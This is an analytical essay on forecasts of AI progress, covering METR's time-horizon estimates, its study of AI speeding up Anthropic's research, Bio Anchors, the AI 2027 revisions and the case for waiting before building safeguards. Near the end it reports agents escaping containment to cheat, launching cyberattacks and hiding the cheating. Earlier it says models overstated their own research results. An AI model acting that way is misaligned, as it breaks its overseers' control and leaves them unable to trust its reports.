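| METR, since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
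| METR, since 2024, tasks as revised in January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's two figures for the period since 2024 differ because they use different sets of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper, although the models were the same.

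METR's latest time horizon estimate, from November 2026, is about a work week (40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra at a 50% success rate. The increase from o3's two hours in April 2025 to Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 is 4.3 doublings in 17 months, or one every four months. The uncertainty is large. The doubling time would be about five months if Astra's true time horizon were 20 hours, and about three months if it were 80 hours.

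Comparisons between successive models are even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, a value that would mean almost no progress. METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

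The doubling time became shorter in 2024 but may have stayed the same since. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours, steady four-month doubling would reach a work year of 2,000 hours in 23 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, reaching it would take 18 months. But the two paths would differ by less than two weeks after two doublings. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis in the table, concludes that METR's data fit both a constant doubling time and a shrinking one.

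Many people expect the doubling time to get shorter. According to Todd, they reason that once a model has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks, it should be able to do so over several months. One reader replied that junior programmers don't develop that way, because someone who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a project of a million lines of code.

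### The speed-up of 2024

The pace of progress on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the number of points the best score rises in a year. Epoch AI found that this pace roughly doubled around April 2024. Todd notes that, at the time, people were saying that training larger models on more text was reaching its limits.

The usual explanation is that companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In this kind of training, a model learns by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. If this explanation is right, there is reason to expect a slowdown, because a company that starts by spending little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending very quickly only until it takes up a large part of the budget.

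For example, a company might triple its total computing power each year and in one year raise the share used for reinforcement learning from 5% to 50%. That training then gets 30 times as much computing power as the year before. The next year it can get at most six times as much again, even if the company stops all other training, and after that only three times as much each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

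The predicted change had not happened by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. The change may still happen in 2027.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has sped up again since then comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

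METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

The interval allows for noise in the scores, but not for METR's choices about how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. The start date of the new trend can matter a great deal. When Anthropic measured its own speed-up in April 2026, it got 1.86 by starting the new trend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 by starting it one model later.

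METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Models also already score near the maximum on the benchmarks, all of which consist of well-specified tasks.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

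Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of how fast training methods are improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

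METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies. But METR had no obvious wish to find a large speed-up. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a multiplier of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

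Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a fuller version shared with METR, the company gave a central estimate slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

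### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Anthropic may simply have had the 2024 speed-up a year later than OpenAI. After METR published its study, the blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models caused the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index, while Anthropic's kept improving at their earlier rate. Anthropic's rate then rose in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. If the whole field had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

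That pattern fits a change in training methods that one company adopted before the other. It also fits METR's account, in which Anthropic's AI tools became good enough to speed up its research in 2026. Nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's speed-up, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Both accounts imply the same speed today, so it's impossible to tell from the public scores which is right.

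Another possibility is that one larger model caused a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd suspected it was about five times larger. A company can't keep making models five times larger every few months. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

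dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. This reading makes the lasting speed-up about two-thirds as large as METR's estimate (an extra 63% instead of an extra 90%), but doesn't remove it. METR's confidence that training compute was not the cause counts against the idea that size explains everything, though its reasons are among the things outsiders can't examine.

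### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

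It starts by assuming that models improve in two ways, through more training compute and through better methods, and that these multiply together. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much as twice the compute. Growth rates therefore add up:

growth in capability = growth in compute + growth from better methods

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any extra growth must come from better methods. If methods supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth, they must now improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total growth rate. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

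The next assumption is about how researchers find better methods. They need labour to think of ideas and write code, and they need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives the two equal weight:

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

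Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Researchers who move faster use up the easy improvements sooner, so each further one takes more work. After several months at the higher speed, maintaining it takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount. Cotra compares this increase in labour to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team ten times larger would achieve less, because its members would have to coordinate.

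The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true multiplier is the 1.4 that METR got with all developers included, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only two to three times. The answer also depends on the equal weights. In April Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through AI assistance would take a speed-up of roughly 40 times, about ten times the fourfold speed-up its staff then reported.

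A more basic weakness of the Cobb–Douglas formula is that it lets extra labour make up for missing experiments without limit. Real projects often have to wait for results. If a project consists of five days of thinking and coding followed by five days of running an experiment, researchers who work ten times as fast finish in five and a half days instead of ten, and working even faster can never bring the total below five. Better planning may reduce the number of experiments, but a company with a fixed supply of compute could still gain little from even very fast researchers.

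Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the calculated ten but only weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Output figures have problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

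In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, took this to mean that AI was as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which he thought very unlikely. Todd reports that Greenblatt's own estimate was 1.6, which would raise overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Todd therefore concluded in May that the speed-up from AI assistance was too small to explain Mythos. The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who doesn't believe that Anthropic's researchers now work several times faster should doubt that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress.

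### What AI agents can do in research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete everyday research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

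Naam finds a large gap between forecasts and real work, using these data and similar figures from Google. Extending METR's trend with the help of Epoch's index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

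Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This matters most when the required success rate is high. If 15% of tasks can't be done, for instance because a file is inaccessible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. It may manage that only on very short tasks, even if it does well on much longer ones. The gap still shows that someone who hands an agent a day's real work can't expect the reliability that METR's tasks imply.

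Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts. But results on tasks of two to four hours suggest faster progress. The odds of success on them, p/(1 − p), nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October. If success falls with task length as in METR's formula with *b* = 1, and the mix of tasks stayed the same, the 50% time horizon also nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. Agents may therefore be far worse at real work than at tests but improving at a similar rate on both.

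AI models have done badly when asked to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

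METR found a similar weakness in its November update. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this to reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

These results don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". But the results imply a limit on how much further the speed-up can go. If choosing directions and judging results took a tenth of researchers' time before AI, and AI can't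 help with them, then researchers can never work more than ten times as fast, however quickly agents do the rest.

### Compute, money and staff

Companies also need chips, and so far the supply has kept growing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. But while the price of renting computing power usually falls by about 30% a year, Todd found in May that it had risen by 30% in four months. This may mean that AI has become more valuable, that companies can't get enough chips, or both.

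Research with AI is expensive as well. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If use per researcher grew 2.5-fold each year at constant prices, it would reach $3.75 million a year after two years. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it gives up the revenue it could earn by selling the same computing power to customers. Research can therefore keep using more AI only if investors and customers keep supplying more money.

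Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, and Cotra doubts that any number of new employees would have produced a similar speed-up. If ideas get harder to find, AI therefore has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at twice the old pace. Progress would then slow in any year when models didn't become more useful to researchers.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the study's most important point for anyone planning ahead, but it is one of the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

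### What each side expects in 2027

People who think the speed-up will compound expect AI to take over most AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of that year, and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

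If nostalgebraist is right, this source will produce no further acceleration, and Anthropic's scores will keep rising at about their present speed. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return towards the older, slower pace. Naam rejects forecasts that in 2027 AI will be doing tasks that take people years. On these views, people would still be choosing research directions at the end of the year.

The table shows the two measures under three possible paths, each starting from 29 index points a year and a 40-hour time horizon in September 2026.

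| Path | Points Anthropic gains in the year to October 2027 | 50% time horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace keeps rising (index speed doubles over the year, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time) | 42 | 1,150 hours |
| Pace stays at its present level | 29 | 640 hours |
| Pace falls back to the earlier trend | 15 | 195 hours |

These measures could show a return to the earlier pace, but they may not distinguish a steady pace from a rising one. METR's 95% interval for the past year runs from about 23 to 43 points, which is consistent with either. METR would also have to find or estimate human completion times for tasks of 640 and 1,150 hours, or about four and seven months of full-time work.

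Repeating Epoch's test with a training method that people invented after the models' training ended would separate the two better. Models that matched that method would be doing the part of research that, according to METR, still depends on people.

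## What a wrong forecast says about the time left

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*, and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. That month Marcus told readers they could "rest more easily" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. The trade publication eWeek drew a similar lesson in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. A year later, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

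People who conclude from a wrong forecast that we have more time are assuming that the forecast predicted events too early, that its dates depend on the part that failed, and that progress will stay at its slower pace. Two well-documented forecasts show that none of these assumptions is safe.

### Bio Anchors and the date that was too late

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, the most prominent AI forecast of its time, gave a median date for AGI in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander concluded that this date was probably about twenty years too late. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in earlier dates, but he explains which inputs he thinks were wrong and why.

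Cotra compared the computation needed to train an AGI with the computation that developers would have. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Nobody knew how many an AGI would take, so Cotra used a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One guess started from the computing power of a human brain and had separate versions for an AI that needs to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another was 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.

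Cotra then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow. This is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. In simplified form, the calculation is

years to AGI = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox checked both forecasts against data from Epoch AI.

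| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

If the gap in 2020 was a factor of a trillion, the simplified formula gives about 22 years at the expected growth rate and 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's more detailed model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

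Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly training methods would become more efficient. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but not on a system that nobody had built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

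Many critics focused on the strange biological guesses, which turned out to matter much less. In the simplified formula, if AGI needs ten times as much computation, it arrives 1.8 years later at the growth rate Cotra expected and one year later at the actual rate. Alexander found that the result barely changed when he dropped every guess except the one based on a human brain that plans over hours to days.

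Other critics came closer. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned training efficiency almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra should have used ranges for key inputs instead of single values. Her model therefore gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the dates many forecasters now expect.

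A sceptic in 2021 could have correctly said that Bio Anchors rested on weak evidence, then wrongly concluded that AGI was further away. Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which means treating doubt about a forecast as a reason to believe that everything will be fine. Doubt doesn't favour an earlier date either. The corrected date of 2030 also comes from a model and could be wrong, since AGI has not arrived.

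### What the authors of *AI 2027* got wrong

*AI 2027* appears to be wrong in the other direction, but news coverage made Kokotajlo's change of view look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek put the revised date for superintelligence at about 2034, which looks like a seven-year delay from 2027.

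But 2027 was the authors' modal year, not their median. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo says that his median had moved to 2028 before publication, too late to rewrite the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with the output of a new model. That model's website also showed results based on the estimates of another author, Eli Lifland, who expects later dates than Kokotajlo. The newspapers were still right that the forecast had moved later, as Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

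The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and arrived at the well-known figure of 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how the group averaged its 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power. When it averaged within each category and then across categories, it got a pace between 58% and 66%. When it used the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because it doesn't want computing power to dominate the result. That is reasonable, but the choice matters, because a goal predicted to take 24 months would take 41 months at 58% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

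One of the largest misses was on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The miss was weak evidence about how soon AI would automate programming. By April 2026 the same authors had found that coding agents were improving faster than they expected. Epoch AI had argued that forecasters as a group shouldn't revise their views much after overestimating benchmark scores, partly because people disagree about how closely benchmarks relate to human-level AI. Someone who forecasts both a score and a date can get the score wrong because the test has faulty problems or because progress has slowed, but only slower progress is a reason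 to change the date.

### Turning a pace into a date

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project concluded that a slower pace probably meant later dates. It calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, AI would make that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the group didn't assume that the pace would stay the same. It expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow in the coming years, and adjusting for that moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

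That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks a goal is 24 months away, and progress in the first year runs at 65% of the expected pace. After 12 months, developers have made 7.8 months' worth of progress and have 16.2 months' worth left. The total time is

12 + 16.2/m

months, where *m* is the pace from then on.

| Pace after the first year | Total time to the goal | Delay compared with the forecast |
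|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52.5 months | 28.5 months |
| 0.65 (no change) | 37 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 28 months | 4 months |
| 1.3 (twice the first year's pace) | 24.5 months | half a month |

If the pace doubles after the first year, almost all the extra time disappears. The forecast date then turns out to be almost exactly right, even though the forecast for the first year was clearly wrong.

Assuming a constant pace can mislead someone planning a safeguard. At the end of the first year, that assumption implies that 25 months are left, so a safeguard that takes 20 months seems to have five months to spare. If the pace then doubles, the goal is 12.5 months away and the safeguard comes seven and a half months too late. If the pace instead falls to 0.4, more than three years are left. The planner can't tell from the first year's measurement which of these will happen. Predicting the pace requires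 an argument about what drives progress, such as whether AI is speeding up research or whether companies are running short of chips.

A late start can also look like a slow pace. Suppose a forecaster expects some measure of AI's usefulness to start at 1 and double every six months, reaching 16 after 24 months. Instead it starts at 0.5 and doubles at the same rate. After 12 months it stands at 2, the level the forecaster expected after six. Someone who concludes that progress is half as fast as forecast will expect the measure to reach 16 after 48 months, but it will take only 30, because the delay stays at six months.

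Similarly, the authors' prediction of how much AI would speed up research on AI software started from too high a level. Their August review says this makes "pace" a less natural way to describe the gap. A forecaster who starts from the wrong level should correct the level, and needs separate evidence before changing the growth rate.

### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows how much time each forecast left. Where a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does. The dates for the April 2026 forecasts are based on the group's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

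| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Time left | Lifland's median | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 39 months | 2031 | 75 months |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 59 months | January 2035 | 108 months |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 38 months | about mid-2033 | 87 months |

By Kokotajlo's forecasts, the delay added 20 months to the time left during 2025, but all of that gain was gone within the next three months. Anyone who postponed work on a safeguard in January because of the extra time would have had reason to regret it by April.

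Lifland revised his forecast in 2025 to correct errors in the group's forecasting model and to take account of METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo had already moved his median back by a year before publication, partly because AI can do well on benchmarks and still be far from able to do the job.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the move back towards earlier dates partly to a new estimate that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. So part of the revision came from a new opinion about what AI needs to be able to do,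 not from measuring how fast it was improving.

The group's nearer milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median estimate for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. By that estimate, the time left fell from nearly four years to 15 months in seven months.

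In August the group added a simple way to estimate this date. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. But if the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same formula would give spring 2030. If uplift doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after an adjustment, it would give November 2027. Small differences in hard-to-collect data can therefore move the date by years.

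The group's fuller model accounts for AI speeding up research. It gave Kokotajlo similar dates whether the authors based it on uplift, revenue or time horizons, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three versions himself, and the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives each author's range for the arrival of an automated coder.

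| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together, share a model and see the same evidence, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart. Lifland's range covers 43 years. It's reasonable to revise a forecast frequently, since new evidence should change people's minds, but a median that moves by a year or more every few months is too uncertain to plan around as a single date.

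Someone who keeps revising a forecast in the same direction is probably reacting too little to each new piece of evidence, and could have guessed which way the next revision would go. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Lifland later moved it more than three years later and then earlier again, so the direction of the next revision is no longer obvious.

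### The revision of November 2026

The largest change came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and have called for a pause.

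They compared several ways of estimating the date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
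| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. METR's study was the biggest reason for the revision, and the other main sources are Anthropic's figures and its staff's reports. If METR's estimate is too high, or Anthropic was merely catching up with its rivals, several of these dates will be wrong at once.

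The authors also don't know why their model failed. They tested several explanations and reached no strong conclusion. Crox could correct Bio Anchors by replacing a wrong growth rate and recalculating, but nobody yet knows which part of this model to replace. The new date therefore deserves less confidence than the agreement between methods suggests. Lifland had pushed his August forecast later than the model's output to allow for unknown mistakes. The same adjustment had helped with an earlier model, but this time the surprise was in the other direction.

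Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were only catching up with evidence that companies had been giving them for months. He writes that "Past predictive failures are not what is important," which goes too far, because the failures of Bio Anchors showed which input to correct. But he sensibly concludes from the uncertainty that a plan is bad if it either depends on AI staying below this level through 2027 or has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

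### Whether forecasts with moving dates can be wrong

When forecasters keep moving their dates, people may suspect that nothing could prove them wrong. Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue more broadly that arguments that AI will cause catastrophe can't be tested, and complain that critics have no standard argument or single text to answer. They wrote for the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose work their opponents say will destroy the world.

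Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they made the *AI 2027* scenario detailed so that people could check it, and they said at publication that concrete predictions would "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". They have since published their own misses. For example, the scenario has China bringing its AI companies' research together in mid-2026, and they say in their August review that this doesn't seem to have happened. They also paid $500 to titotal, a blogger who had found mistakes in the model behind the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the main correction would have moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

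That answers the charge for predictions with a number and a near date, but it works less well for the arrival of AGI. Lifland's August forecast would still be compatible with there being no automated coder in 2060. The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if companies did slow down, people could argue for years about whether a forecast had failed.

The fairest test is to keep every dated version of a forecast and score each one separately. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030. If none exists by then and nobody has slowed development, that forecast will score badly, even if he has since changed the date several times.

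Company leaders' forecasts are often harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50%, but that the probability it has in mind is unclear. It also warns that outsiders may not be able to judge the result promptly if a company keeps its most powerful AI to itself. The post expects Anthropic's forecast to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It gives an earlier milestone to check, which is whether by early 2027 AI succeeds more often than not at tasks that take a company's own research engineers a full day. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours.

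Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* can be checked at the end of December. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion during 2026. A central run of its original model also had the 80% time horizon reaching about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. That prediction will probably fail, because METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours even at a 50% success rate. However, its authors think AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of their scenario.

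## The case for waiting for evidence before building safeguards

Forecasts of AI have moved by years in both directions, so a planner can't rely on any single date. Some people conclude that it is better to wait until the dangers are clearer and then respond. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI advances slowly, or at least gradually.
2. Its dangers will therefore appear in mild forms before severe ones.
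3. Safeguards that people design before then will fit the wrong systems.
4. Early rules have costs of their own.
5. So it is better to learn and respond as evidence comes in.

The claims about badly fitting safeguards and costly rules could be true at any speed of progress. If anything, safeguard designs go out of date sooner when AI changes quickly. But the conclusion that it is better to wait does depend on speed, because responding later works only if enough time passes between clear evidence and serious harm. Mild dangers may well come before serious ones even when progress is fast, but then they give little warning. Progress can also be both gradual and fast, since an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year without any sudden jump.

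### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known analogy for this argument. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil with combating overpopulation on Mars. People might have to deal with it in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). Ng's written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, includes the line "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

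Ng claimed that the danger was very far away and that nobody knew how to work on it usefully. To support the first claim, he pointed to machine translation. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

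Ng was right that better AI needed new ideas, but one of them, the transformer, arrived two years after his interview and greatly improved translation. By September 2026, 11 years after the interview, AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. These actions were dangerous and against instructions, whether or not the agents were evil or conscious.

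Ng's other claim was stronger in 2015, when a researcher who wanted to monitor AI agents had almost none to monitor. Researchers can now test safeguards on existing systems, but they still can't test them on much more capable systems that haven't been built.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed policy for acting without a forecast. They call it resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

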